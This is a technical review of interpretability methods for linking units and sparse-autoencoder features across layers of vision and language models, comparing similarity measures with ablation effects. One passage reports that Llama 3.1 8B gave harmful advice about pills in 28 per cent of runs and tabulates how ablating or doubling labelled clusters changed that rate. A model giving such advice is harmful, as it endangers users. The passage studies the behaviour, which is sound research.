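The top patches of a polysemantic unit may be of several kinds. NeurFlow clusters them into semantic groups by the average activation of each channel in the layer below. Each core upstream unit then has a separate link to each group. For a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, an upstream whisker detector could have a strong link to the cat patches and a weak one to the car patches.

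NeurFlow weights a link by the upstream unit's score on the patches in that group, divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all the core upstream units. This divides what one downstream unit receives among its sources, whereas GCC divides an upstream unit's effect among the downstream units. NeurFlow's weights are therefore closer to measuring what the downstream unit depends on, but, as in GCC, the division removes the size of the effect.

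NeurFlow next clusters the semantic groups of all the core units in a layer and merges units whose semantic groups fall into the same cluster. A unit with two meanings can belong to two merged groups. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, names each merged group from its patches and describes how groups in one layer contribute to those in the next. Its instructions allow it to answer that two groups share no features. In that case the link stays in the graph unexplained, whereas GCC's alignment test would probably have removed it.

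The weight between two merged groups is the sum of the weights between their members. These weights can be positive or negative, so the weights from two members of the same group can cancel, even though the downstream unit depends on both members.

### How well the selected units hold up

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). For 50 downstream units from ten classes, they compared removing the core upstream units with removing each of 100 random sets of the same size (10, 30 or 50 units). In every layer tested, removing the core units left fewer of the original patches on average. Removing a few of the random sets left even fewer, but the difference was negligible.

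Beating random sets is weak evidence for the team's claim that the selected sets are close to optimal. In a layer of 2,048 channels, a random set of ten contains on average only 0.05 of the ten most important units. A harder test is the older rule of choosing the upstream units with the largest weights. NeurFlow's loss was lower than this rule's by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet, or about four patches in 50 and less than one, respectively. Rajaram and colleagues had found large weights a poor guide to which neurons matter for classification. But for a single downstream unit one convolution away, large weights seem to work nearly as well as gradients, at least in GoogLeNet. Gradients also work between layers that no single set of weights connects.

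A second experiment measured classification accuracy for 50 classes. The team masked either the core units or every unit except them, in one layer or in all layers from the classifier down to a chosen depth. Masking the core units lowered accuracy much more than masking random ones. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the core units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while random masking had little effect. Retaining 16 core units per downstream unit preserved accuracy far better than retaining random units, though results were less stable with four or eight core units.

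The retaining test is stronger than GCC's removal test because it measures whether the selected units are enough. It would be more convincing if it also included images from other classes. Units chosen for their support of "bee" might make a network predict "bee" for any image, and a test on bee photographs alone would not reveal this. Because the experiment retains or masks whole units, it also can't show whether NeurFlow's links between them are correct.

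The third test comes closest to testing links. For ten downstream units, Cao and colleagues removed 500 random sets of upstream units and compared the resulting loss with the sum of the removed units' absolute gradient scores. When each set contained a single unit, the strength of the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation weakened as the sets grew towards 50 units.

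Some decline is expected because summing absolute scores ignores how units interact. Removing an excitatory and an inhibitory unit together may barely change the downstream unit, even though their absolute scores sum to a large predicted effect. The gradient score is therefore better evidence for a single link than for the claim that 16 particular units jointly define a concept.

A case study also tests whether the groups' names match their effects on the output. Earlier researchers had used image captions to argue that ResNet50 relies on flower petals to recognise bees. NeurFlow found groups for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds in the last block. On images that the network had wrongly classified as bees, masking the petal group or the background group changed the prediction, while masking random units had little effect. The images whose "bee" score fell most when a group was masked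 also showed the feature in that group's name, so the names fit the groups' effects, at least for this class.

### Supernodes in attribution graphs

The links in an attribution graph also come from dependence, calculated from gradients within a substitute model. A much-studied example uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". For a small Gemma 2 model, the graph has 1,182 features even after pruning. To make such a graph readable, a person merges features with related meanings into *supernodes*, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and reads the links between those. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that this can take a researcher one to two hours per graph.

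The reader usually relies on the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the next words it promotes or suppresses. A polysemantic feature can join a supernode for the one meaning that matters for the prompt. Many features join no supernode. The public hand-made version of the Dallas graph has only 21 features, in five supernodes.

Drawing only the supernodes brings back the double filter, because a feature that passed the dependence test is still dropped if it has no clear meaning. Patel and colleagues automated the merging by having GPT-5 mini write a description of each feature and then group the descriptions. On 100 prompts about capitals, their heavily pruned graphs averaged 44.6 features, of which 17.8 stayed ungrouped. Some of these losses are intentional, since the instructions exclude most grammatical features. When the team used ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features,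 78 per cent stayed ungrouped.

The automatic groups compare well with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and picked its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6 per cent for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method, which used such descriptions to form its groups. When the model had to recognise activating texts instead, the scores were 81.7 per cent for the automatic groups and 81.8 per cent for the human ones.

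On the capitals prompts, the pipeline found a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 cases. As expected, suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Arithmetic was much harder. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the rough size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge still picked the right member 87 per cent of the time. The features in each group resembled each other, but in ways that had little to do with how the model adds. This may be partly because the pipeline ignores the features' layers,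 positions and links to each other.

### Grouping by measured behaviour

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a handful of new prompts instead of by existing labels. For the Dallas graph, a language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", which keep the style of the original but change its content. The pipeline records where each feature fires in each probe, then applies fixed rules:

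- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes takes that word as its name, for example "Texas".
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on words such as "is" and "the" takes its name from a nearby content word that it appears to promote, for example "Say (Austin)".
- A feature whose activation is spread across many words, with no single word standing out, gets a name such as "(containing) related".

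Most of the remaining features take the name of the content word on which they fire most strongly, even if their peak moves between related words. Features with the same role and name then form a supernode.

One feature in layer 20 shows why using several prompts helps. On the original prompt it peaks on "is", which makes it look like a detector for that word. Across the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and its strongest activation comes just before "capital", so the pipeline names it "Say (capital)". However, the rules infer what a feature promotes only from when it fires and the words nearby, without measuring its effect.

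The June 2026 revision of the paper does measure effects, by trying to swap one answer for another. To change "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul", for example, it suppresses the supernodes for Indiana and amplifies those for Minnesota. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, 72.8 per cent of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features from the same layers. The success rate was 77.8 per cent for books, 41.7 per cent for products and 18.9 per cent for paintings, and never above 7.6 per cent for random features.

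The headline figure for states depends on choosing the best of seven supernode combinations for each pair, and on adjusting the intervention strength when the first attempt failed. With the same combination for every pair and the default strength, the best success rate was 43.6 per cent. That is still far above the result for random features, even though they also got several attempts and adjusted strengths.

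Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic supernodes with the hand-made ones for Dallas. Starting from each of the other 49 states, the automatic supernodes redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the hand-made ones in 38. The hand-made supernodes amplified an average of four features at a time, compared with 96.5 for the automatic ones. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels among the human-selected features, no swap succeeded. Amplifying the 100 features with the most influence in the graph, without using labels, succeeded in six cases. The labels therefore contain information about the features' function that is missing from the influence scores.

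None of this tests the links between supernodes. If an experimenter amplifies "Texas" and "Say (Austin)" together and the model outputs "Austin", the first supernode may still have no influence on the second.

In some of the failures, a group's label fits its inputs but not its effect. Amplifying the Kansas features in a prompt about Vermont produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the group represents Kansas cities in general. In a swap from Windows to the headset maker Oculus, amplifying the "company" features produced "Rift", the name of a headset, instead of the founder's name, apparently because those features encode the product.

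### Different effects under one label

Two features can respond to the same words and have opposite effects on the model's output. If one "Texas" feature has a link of 3 to "say Austin" and another has a link of −2, merging them gives a weak positive link of 1, which hides two strong influences that mostly cancel.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, report that such pairs are common among neurons. Their automatic method gives each neuron two lists of numbers for each prompt. One records how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next word. If two neurons' input lists have a cosine similarity of $p$ and their output lists have one of $q$, ADAG sets any negative value to zero and calculates

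$$s = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

It then averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Two neurons with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ score 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. If $q$ is negative, they score zero no matter how similar their inputs are.

On prompts about capitals, a standard clustering method applied to the same lists produced groups in which 10 to 14 per cent of pairs had entirely opposite effects on the output. ADAG reduced this to 0.1 per cent or less, but its score is designed to do that, so the low figure doesn't show that the groups are right in other respects. The standard method's result is more informative, because the method mixed opposing neurons even though it had information about outputs. A person grouping by activating texts alone would be less likely to notice the conflict.

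For the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Removing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent, while removing one labelled "not [southern capitals]" raised it to 98.4 per cent. Grouping by topic could easily have combined the second cluster with neurons that promote southern capitals.

Labels that take outputs into account can still mislead. Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful advice about pills, which it did in 28 per cent of 50 normal runs. They then removed or doubled the activations of individual clusters and measured how often the advice was harmful:

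| Cluster label | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the result, since removing a cluster that redirects the model towards safety should make harmful advice more common. "Medication safety deflection" sounds equally protective, but removing that cluster eliminated harmful advice, while removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. These mismatches may arise because ADAG measured the clusters' contributions to the first word of the reply, while the judge rated the whole reply, and a push towards a cautious opening may not lead to cautious advice.

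## How well similarity predicts a causal effect

Comparing the decoder directions of two SAEs takes far less compute than ablating features one at a time. If ablating a feature nearly always had a strong effect on features with similar decoder directions and almost never on dissimilar ones, most ablations would be unnecessary. Checking this requires measuring both similarity and ablation effect for the same pairs of features.

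Two measures of a similarity cut-off are *precision*, the share of pairs above it that have a strong ablation effect, and *recall*, the share of all strong-effect pairs that lie above it. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pairs have strong effects, and a cut-off selects 100 pairs, of which 80 have strong effects. Precision is 80 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a random selection, so most links drawn from this cut-off would be correct. Recall is only 16 per cent, because the cut-off misses the other 420 strong-effect pairs.

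### Whether the effect rises with similarity

Balcells and colleagues tested feature pairs from the whole range of similarity in GPT-2 small. They divided the scores for each of their four activation measures (Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity) into ten equal bins. From each of the model's 11 pairs of adjacent layers, they drew ten random feature pairs per bin, or 1,100 per measure. For each feature pair, they set the upstream feature to zero and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature.

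An SAE never reproduces a layer's activations exactly, so passing its reconstruction to the next layer would change the downstream features even without an ablation. The team therefore saved the reconstruction error from the normal run and added it back after zeroing the feature, so that any change downstream came from the ablation.

The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of the causal effect and say that their similarity links often, but not always, correspond to causal ones.

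We can learn little about precision from a rising average. If one pair in a bin has an effect of 10 and nine have none, the average is 1, the same as if all ten pairs had an effect of 1. The team also recorded raw changes in activation, which are hard to compare between features with different scales.

The design is even less informative about recall, because it samples every bin equally while nearly all of the 6 billion possible pairs have similarities close to zero. The lowest bin supplied 110 pairs per measure. If one in 10,000 low-similarity pairs had a strong effect, the model would have about 600,000 such links, or two for every feature, but the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them.

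A similar pair with no measured effect may still be causally linked. Balcells and colleagues ablated only one feature at a time, and they point out that a second upstream feature may keep the downstream feature active when the first is removed.

Laptev and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the upstream feature with the highest decoder cosine matters more than its close competitors. They chose five random tokens from each of 35 web texts and, for each token, sampled up to 25 active features at each of layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, which gave 13,106 downstream features. For each feature, they found the nearest match in the previous layer's residual stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They removed the matches active at that token and checked whether the downstream feature switched off. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a random choice from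 the five nearest features.

The random choice switched off the downstream feature much less often than the nearest match did. This is a demanding comparison, because the random choice was itself the nearest match about one time in five. The success rate counts only cases where the match was active, so inactivity among lower-ranked features can't alone explain the difference. Small differences in cosine near the top of the ranking therefore help predict dependence. But all the candidates were close neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show how many features with low cosines would have had an effect.

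It also leaves out downstream features with no active match. When Laptev and colleagues sorted Gemma's features by apparent source in a separate experiment, the largest group had no active match in any of the three places. They suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may be responsible, but either way, decoder cosine provided no link to test for these features.

Removing one active match often did not switch off the downstream feature. If the feature had matches in both the residual stream and one of the other outputs, it usually switched off only after the team had removed them all. In many cases it was about as likely to stay on with no active match left as to switch off, so something other than the matched features was keeping it on. Removing the five nearest features instead of one made little difference for matches in the attention or neuron outputs. It helped mainly when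 a feature had a match in the residual stream as well as in one of those outputs.

Matches in the residual stream had the most influence, as we would expect if many of the downstream features were copies of upstream ones. Decoder cosine may therefore have succeeded in this experiment in large part because of copying.

### Building a list of candidate transitions

Droste and colleagues report enough counts to calculate both precision and recall. They studied triples of features in Pythia-160M, each made up of a *state feature* in the residual stream after layer 7, an *update feature* in the output of layer 8's neurons, and a *target feature* in the residual stream after layer 8. They suspected that a state feature and an update feature could together produce a target feature that resembles neither, a connection that comparing features two at a time would miss.

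Each of the three SAEs has 33,024 features, so there are about 36 trillion possible triples. To find promising ones, the team ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the most active features at each token. They encoded the residual stream with and without the neurons' output to measure how much the neurons changed each target feature. At each token, they kept the triples with the largest product of state activation, update activation and change in the target. This left 199 million triples, of which 262,735 remained after the team discarded those with too few activations or joint occurrences.

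They ranked these by an interaction score:

$$I = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\text{std}(z)},$$

where $z$ is the target's activation, and the conditions $s$ and $u$ mean that the state or update feature is active. Suppose that the target averages 5 when both are active, 0.2 when the state feature is active, 0.5 when the update feature is active, and 0.1 overall. The top of the fraction is then 5 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 4.4. If the target instead averages 5 whenever the update feature is active, and the state feature makes no difference, it is 5 − 0.1 − 5 + 0.1 = 0. The score favours targets that depend on the combination, and gives no credit to an update feature that produces the target by itself.

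Finally, the team ablated the update feature in every triple. They searched 4 million tokens for positions where the state and update features were both active, subtracted the update feature's contribution from the neurons' output there, and re-encoded the resulting residual stream. They counted an effect as strong if the target rose or fell by at least two of its standard deviations. Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 had strong effects, a base rate of 14.5 per cent.

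### Precision and recall

The counts below are for an analyst who accepts a link only when the update and target features have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The second row and the totals for weaker effects follow by subtraction.

| Update–target cosine | Strong effect | Weaker effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 2,254 | 957 | 3,211 |
| Below 0.7 | 35,871 | 223,653 | 259,524 |
| All triples | 38,125 | 224,610 | 262,735 |

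From the first row and the total number of strong effects,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2{,}254}{3{,}211} = 70.2\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2{,}254}{38{,}125} = 5.9\%.$$

A high cosine is useful evidence of a strong effect, which is almost five times as likely above the cut-off as in the whole list. A low cosine is almost no evidence against one, since 13.8 per cent of the triples below the cut-off still had strong effects, compared with 14.5 per cent of the whole list. An analyst who selected links by this rule would be right about seven in ten of them but would miss 94 per cent of the strong ones.

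The low recall is partly due to the strict cut-off, which selects only 3,211 triples. Even if all of them had strong effects, recall could not exceed 8.4 per cent. At a cut-off of 0.5, the rule selects 5,855 triples, of which 3,876 are strong. Precision falls slightly to 66.2 per cent, and recall rises to only 10.2 per cent, where the maximum possible is 15.4 per cent. Triples with cosines between 0.5 and 0.7 had strong effects 61.3 per cent of the time, so discarding them loses many good candidates.

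Droste and colleagues instead emphasise that in 88.0 per cent of the strong triples (33,550), the update–target cosine and the state–target cosine are both below 0.7. The remaining 4,575 reach 0.7 on at least one. Of these, 2,254 reach it on the update–target cosine, so the other 2,321 reach it only on the state–target cosine. Accepting a triple when either cosine reaches 0.7 would give a recall of 12.0 per cent, about twice that of the update–target cosine alone. The precision of this rule is unknown without a count of all triples, strong or weak, with a high state–target cosine.

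Counting those 2,321 triples as successes for similarity is generous, because the experiment removed the update feature and left the state feature in place. A high state–target cosine suggests that the target carries over the state feature, but it gives no reason to expect the target to change when the update feature is removed. The 5.9 per cent figure is more relevant to whether similarity between two units predicts the effect of ablating one of them.

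Lowering both cut-offs to 0.4 reduces the share of strong triples missed from 88.0 to 62.1 per cent, but the precision of this rule is also unknown.

These percentages are calculated over triples, and the same pair of update and target features can appear in many triples. If an update feature strongly affects a target feature with each of 20 different state features, that pair counts as 20 strong triples. Precision and recall over distinct pairs could be higher or lower, depending on whether the pairs that repeat most tend to have high cosines.

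### What the ablation leaves out

The atlas might seem to show that the geometry of features is a poor guide to their effects. It shows this only for a comparison of decoder directions. After removing the update feature, the team encoded the residual stream of the same layer, so no further part of the language model came between the ablation and the measurement. The input to the target feature therefore fell by

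$$a_u\,(d_u \cdot e_t),$$

which is Dunefsky and colleagues' estimate of a link from the update feature $u$ to the target $t$. The only remaining step is the SAE's own selection rule, which keeps the 100 most active features and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the update feature has an activation of 10 and $d_u \cdot e_t$ is 0.1. Removing the update feature lowers the target's input by 1. If the target stays among the 100 selected features and has a standard deviation of 0.25, the change is four standard deviations and counts as strong. The decoder cosine could still be low, because it depends only on the two features' decoder vectors, and not on the target's encoder vector, the update feature's activation or the target's standard deviation.

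Droste and colleagues used only decoder cosines as baselines. Multiplying the update feature's activation by $d_u \cdot e_t$ would probably have found many more of the strong effects, because that product is very close to what the ablation measures. The result is still important for methods that match features by decoder cosine, but it doesn't rule out finding the same transitions by combining the SAEs' weights with activation data.

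The team interprets most of the strong, low-cosine transitions as interactions between the state and update features. The main experiment doesn't establish this, because ablating the update feature alone would have the same effect on the target if the state feature merely happened to be active at the same tokens. The interaction score is evidence that the combination matters, but it is a statistical association. A causal test would require removing the state feature, the update feature and then both, and comparing the effects on the target. In the smaller experiment on state features, the team measured the change in the update feature rather than in the target.

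An effect counts as strong at two standard deviations, which is a low bar for a sparse feature. A stricter threshold might change both precision and recall. The definition also includes cases in which ablating the update feature raises the target, because the update feature had been suppressing it. A rule that looks for high positive cosines is not designed to find suppression, so it will tend to miss these cases.

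### The weaker result in Gemma

Droste and colleagues repeated the analysis between layers 21 and 22 of a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, using SAEs that other researchers had trained. The candidate list was similar in length, with 231,198 triples, but they ablated only the 30,000 with the highest interaction scores to save computing time. Of these, 12,139 (40.5 per cent) had strong effects.

Decoder cosine was a much better predictor here than in Pythia. Of the strong triples, 53.6 per cent were below 0.7 on both cosines, compared with 88.0 per cent in Pythia, and 18.9 per cent were below 0.4 on both, compared with 62.1 per cent. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 8,278 of the strong triples, or 68.2 per cent. The 30,000 with the highest state–target cosines included only 13.8 per cent of them.

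If both selections came from the full candidate list, a random 30,000 would have included about 13.0 per cent of the strong triples. The update–target cosine was therefore about five times better than chance, while the state–target cosine was hardly better. This fits the ablation, which did not alter the state feature.

We can't compare the 68.2 per cent in Gemma directly with the 5.9 per cent in Pythia, because the Gemma selection includes about 13 per cent of the candidate list and the 0.7 cut-off in Pythia selects only 1.2 per cent. A fairer comparison would select the same share of candidates in both models. The figures for triples below both cut-offs are more comparable, and they also suggest that similarity predicts effects better in Gemma.

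This is a little surprising because the team chose the Gemma triples by ranking them on their interaction score. That score excludes cases where an update feature produces its target regardless of the state feature, and we expect many of these direct effects to have high cosines. The ranking should therefore have made effects harder to predict from cosine. Droste and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference between the models, including model size, layer choice, SAE type and the limited number of ablations.

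The selection of candidates also affects the Pythia figures, even though the team ablated every triple on the candidate list. A triple made the list only if it had strong activations and the target changed noticeably when the neurons' output was present. Randomly chosen triples would surely have strong effects much less often than 14.5 per cent of the time. Strong transitions that never reached the list don't count as misses, so the 5.9 per cent recall applies only to promising candidates, not to all the links in the model. The team describes the atlas as precision-oriented and doesn't claim it is exhaustive.

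### Starting from strong weights

The converse question is how often two strongly connected features represent the same thing. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) provide some evidence in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, using features they trained to correspond across layers.

In the sparse-to-sparse method, a layer's features must predict which features will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. A decoder turns the layer's features into predicted residual stream activations, and the next layer's encoder turns these activations into features. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards, so that each layer has a fixed target to predict.

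Kaneko and colleagues measure the connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$ in the next layer as $d_i \cdot e_j$. They calculate the share of each feature's total absolute connection strength that goes to its five strongest targets. Averaged over eight language models, this share was 0.537 for sparse-to-sparse features and about 0.22 for ordinary SAEs. The researchers acknowledge that training partly optimises for this result, so they don't treat it as independent evidence.

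One of their controls shows why a few strong weights shouldn't be taken as evidence of dependence. They trained an unrestricted map from one layer's features to the next layer's, without passing through the residual stream. The five strongest targets then received an even larger share of the weight, 0.766, yet the first layer's feature scores predicted only 30.9 per cent of the variance in the next layer's. Treating the residual stream as unchanged between the layers gave 32.3 per cent, and the sparse-to-sparse features reached 58.7 per cent.

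For 50 features in layer 17 of GPT-2 Large, the team also compared each feature with its strongest target. They used one language model to describe each feature from ten texts that activate it, and another to judge whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept. The second model judged that they did for 72 per cent of the sparse-to-sparse pairs and 2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The rate was 48 per cent for e2e-SAEs, a type of SAE whose training also takes the language model's output into account.

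Strong connections and shared meaning therefore occur together far more often than they would by chance. But for the e2e-SAEs, about half of the strongest connections joined features with different descriptions, and a method that required matching labels would have discarded them. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the describing model or the judge, and with a sample of 50, the estimate is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points. The sampled connections were also calculated as products of directions, and nobody ablated these pairs to test whether the downstream features depended on the upstream ones.

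The team did run ablations, but on groups of features. They zeroed the one, two, four or eight most active features in a layer and measured the change in the model's predictions for the next word. The average change was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse features and 0.185 for e2e-SAE features. In Pythia-160M the order was reversed, although the sparse-to-sparse features still had much more concentrated connections. These results give some indication of how important the active features are to the output, but they don't show whether a feature's strongest target is the one that changes most when that feature is removed.

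### Matching features within one layer

Two further studies from 2026 compare similarity with ablation inside a single layer. Researchers match features within a layer to find out whether two descriptions of the same activations pick out the same thing. No signal passes between the matched features, so this task differs from linking an upstream unit to a downstream one. The studies still show how far a high cosine can be trusted under easier conditions.

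*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Since the correct directions are known, Bal could check whether an SAE had found them. Bal compared a good SAE with a deliberately poor one, and counted a known feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a decoder cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The next step was to present inputs that contained only the known feature, zero the matching SAE feature and measure the change in the network's output.

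In the final version of the experiment, the good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches never fired when the known feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. The poor SAE recovered 18, and three of its matches failed in the same way. The cosines of these five matches ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998. The paper's abstract gives a higher failure rate of up to 77 per cent for the poor SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 matched pairs failed, counting any pairs with a cosine below 0.90.

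Both failures in the good SAE come from ignoring the sign of the cosine. In each case, the matched SAE feature points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the known feature and fires for a different one. Its signed cosine would be close to −1, so a method that required a high positive cosine, as the cross-layer studies do, would have rejected it.

For the matches that fired, Bal compared cosine with the specificity of the ablation, meaning the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the others. Cosine correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.859 across 21 pairs in the good SAE, accounting for about 74 per cent of the variance, and at 0.471 across 18 pairs in the poor one, accounting for about 22 per cent. Bal concludes that cosine is least reliable for the SAEs that most need checking. That may be right, but with only 18 pairs, the correlation in the poor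 SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.77. A small test on GPT-2 small adds little, since only seven of 83 concepts had a match above the cut-off, and one of the seven never fired.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with real image models on a larger scale. SAEs that start from different random numbers learn different features even when their training data are identical. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using two image models, and matched features one to one by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 matched pairs per setting. For each pair, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the two changes in the model's final output:

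$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2},$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes from the first and second ablations, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that has the right effect at half the strength only just passes.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of the matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one with random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The closest available match therefore has the same effect much more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

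Li also tested how well the features' directions predict which pairs pass. Li's rule predicted that a pair would pass if the cosine was at least 0.96 between the decoder directions and at least 0.71 between the encoder directions, with both thresholds fitted in a separate setting. The rule was wrong for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs in any setting. Always predicting failure would be wrong for 12 per cent of pairs in a setting where 12 per cent pass.

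This rule is far more accurate than decoder cosine was in the transition atlas, as we should expect. If two features add the same vectors to the same layer, everything after that layer must respond to their removal in the same way. There is no such guarantee when the question is whether an upstream feature changes a downstream one. The rule also uses a much stricter decoder cut-off than 0.7 and checks what each feature reads as well as what it writes.

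Even within one layer, decoder cosine alone is not enough. In one check, Li kept an SAE's decoder directions but reassigned the encoder directions among its features. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed, because the matched features fired on different parts of the images.

A second rule, which Li added after seeing the first results, takes this into account by comparing what two features contribute to the layer's activations:

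$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all image positions, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. If two features have identical directions and equally large activations but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The rule predicts failure because 0.4 exceeds the limit of 0.25, even though the decoder cosine is 1.

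This rule was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs on the same images, and it also made fewer errors than the direction-based rule on a second sample of features. It needs activation data but no ablation runs, so it can screen matches with little computation. One of its wrong predictions recurred on a third, independent set of images, so testing more images would not remove every error.

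## Why dependence and similarity come apart

In Pythia-160M, most of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues measured were between features with low decoder cosines. Several simple arrangements of units produce this kind of mismatch and can be worked through by hand. The examples below use a dataset of 10,000 images, and each upstream unit is either on (1) or off (0) for each image. The upstream unit is called $A$, or $A_1$ and $A_2$ if there are two, and the downstream unit is called $B$. Ablating a unit means setting it to zero.

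### Shared input

Suppose an earlier signal $S$ is on for 1,000 images. Unit $A$ copies $S$, and unit $B$ copies it through a skip connection, with no weight from $A$ to $B$. Both units fire on the same 1,000 images, so their Jaccard similarity and correlation are 1. Ablating $A$ does not change $B$, because $B$ gets $S$ directly. The same can happen without a skip connection if $A$ and another upstream unit both copy $S$ and $B$ reads only the other unit.

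We should expect shared input to cause fewer mismatches among residual-stream SAE features than among neurons or attention heads. Zeroing a neuron leaves the shared input $S$ in the residual stream, where $B$ can still read it. Ablating an SAE feature on the residual stream subtracts the feature's decoder direction from the stream, which may remove much of $S$ and so reduce $B$'s activation.

In GPT-2 small, name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that researchers first took the backup heads for a different type of component because they move names only when the main heads fail. However, backup heads also move names on more general text, and they do so on the original task if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the main heads read. Rushing and Nanda infer that both types of head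 probably respond to the same stimulus. If so, their similarity is not evidence that the main heads pass names to the backups.

### Conjunction

Now let $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if both upstream units are on and 0 otherwise. $A_1$ fires on 1,000 images, $A_2$ fires on 400, and both fire on 100, so $B$ fires on those 100. Ablating $A_1$ changes $B$ from 1 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$ on all 100, so the dependence is complete.

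Necessity is 1 for $A_1$, because $B$ never fires without it, but sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are only 0.1. For $A_2$, necessity is also 1, and the other two scores are 0.25. A rule requiring a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 would discard both links, and $B$ would seem to have no upstream source. This may explain some of the features in GPT-2 small that have no close counterpart in the previous layer. For example, Balcells and colleagues found a feature for lamb with a necessity of at least 0.999 for two upstream features, one for animals, specifically sheep, and one for the word "Lamb".

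The dependence can also look weak. Even if the experimenter averages only over the images on which $A_1$ fires, the mean drop in $B$ is 0.1.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a more detailed example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it because they scored links by their effect on the model's output. Mueller reran the method, scoring links by their effect on the feature's own activation instead. In the new graph, features that fire on all commas feed features that fire only on commas in lists of numbers. Another chain runs from detectors for particular numbers to detectors for number sequences, then to detectors for increasing sequences. Most commas are not in number lists, so the overlap between the two kinds of comma feature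 is presumably low, but the narrowing from one to the other is the part of the computation we want to understand.

### Redundancy

If $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, either upstream unit is enough to turn $B$ on. Suppose both fire on the same 100 images. Ablating either one leaves $B$ at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. As with a shared input, the activations overlap completely and each single ablation has no effect, but in this case, which philosophers call overdetermination, both links are real.

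We can tell redundancy from conjunction by changing which upstream units are on before we intervene. The table gives the change in $B$ on an image where both upstream units are normally on. In the last column, the experimenter starts with both units ablated and restores only $A_1$.

| Downstream unit | Ablate $A_1$ | Ablate $A_2$ | Ablate both | Restore $A_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction: $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 1)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
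| Redundancy: $\min(1, A_1 + A_2)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
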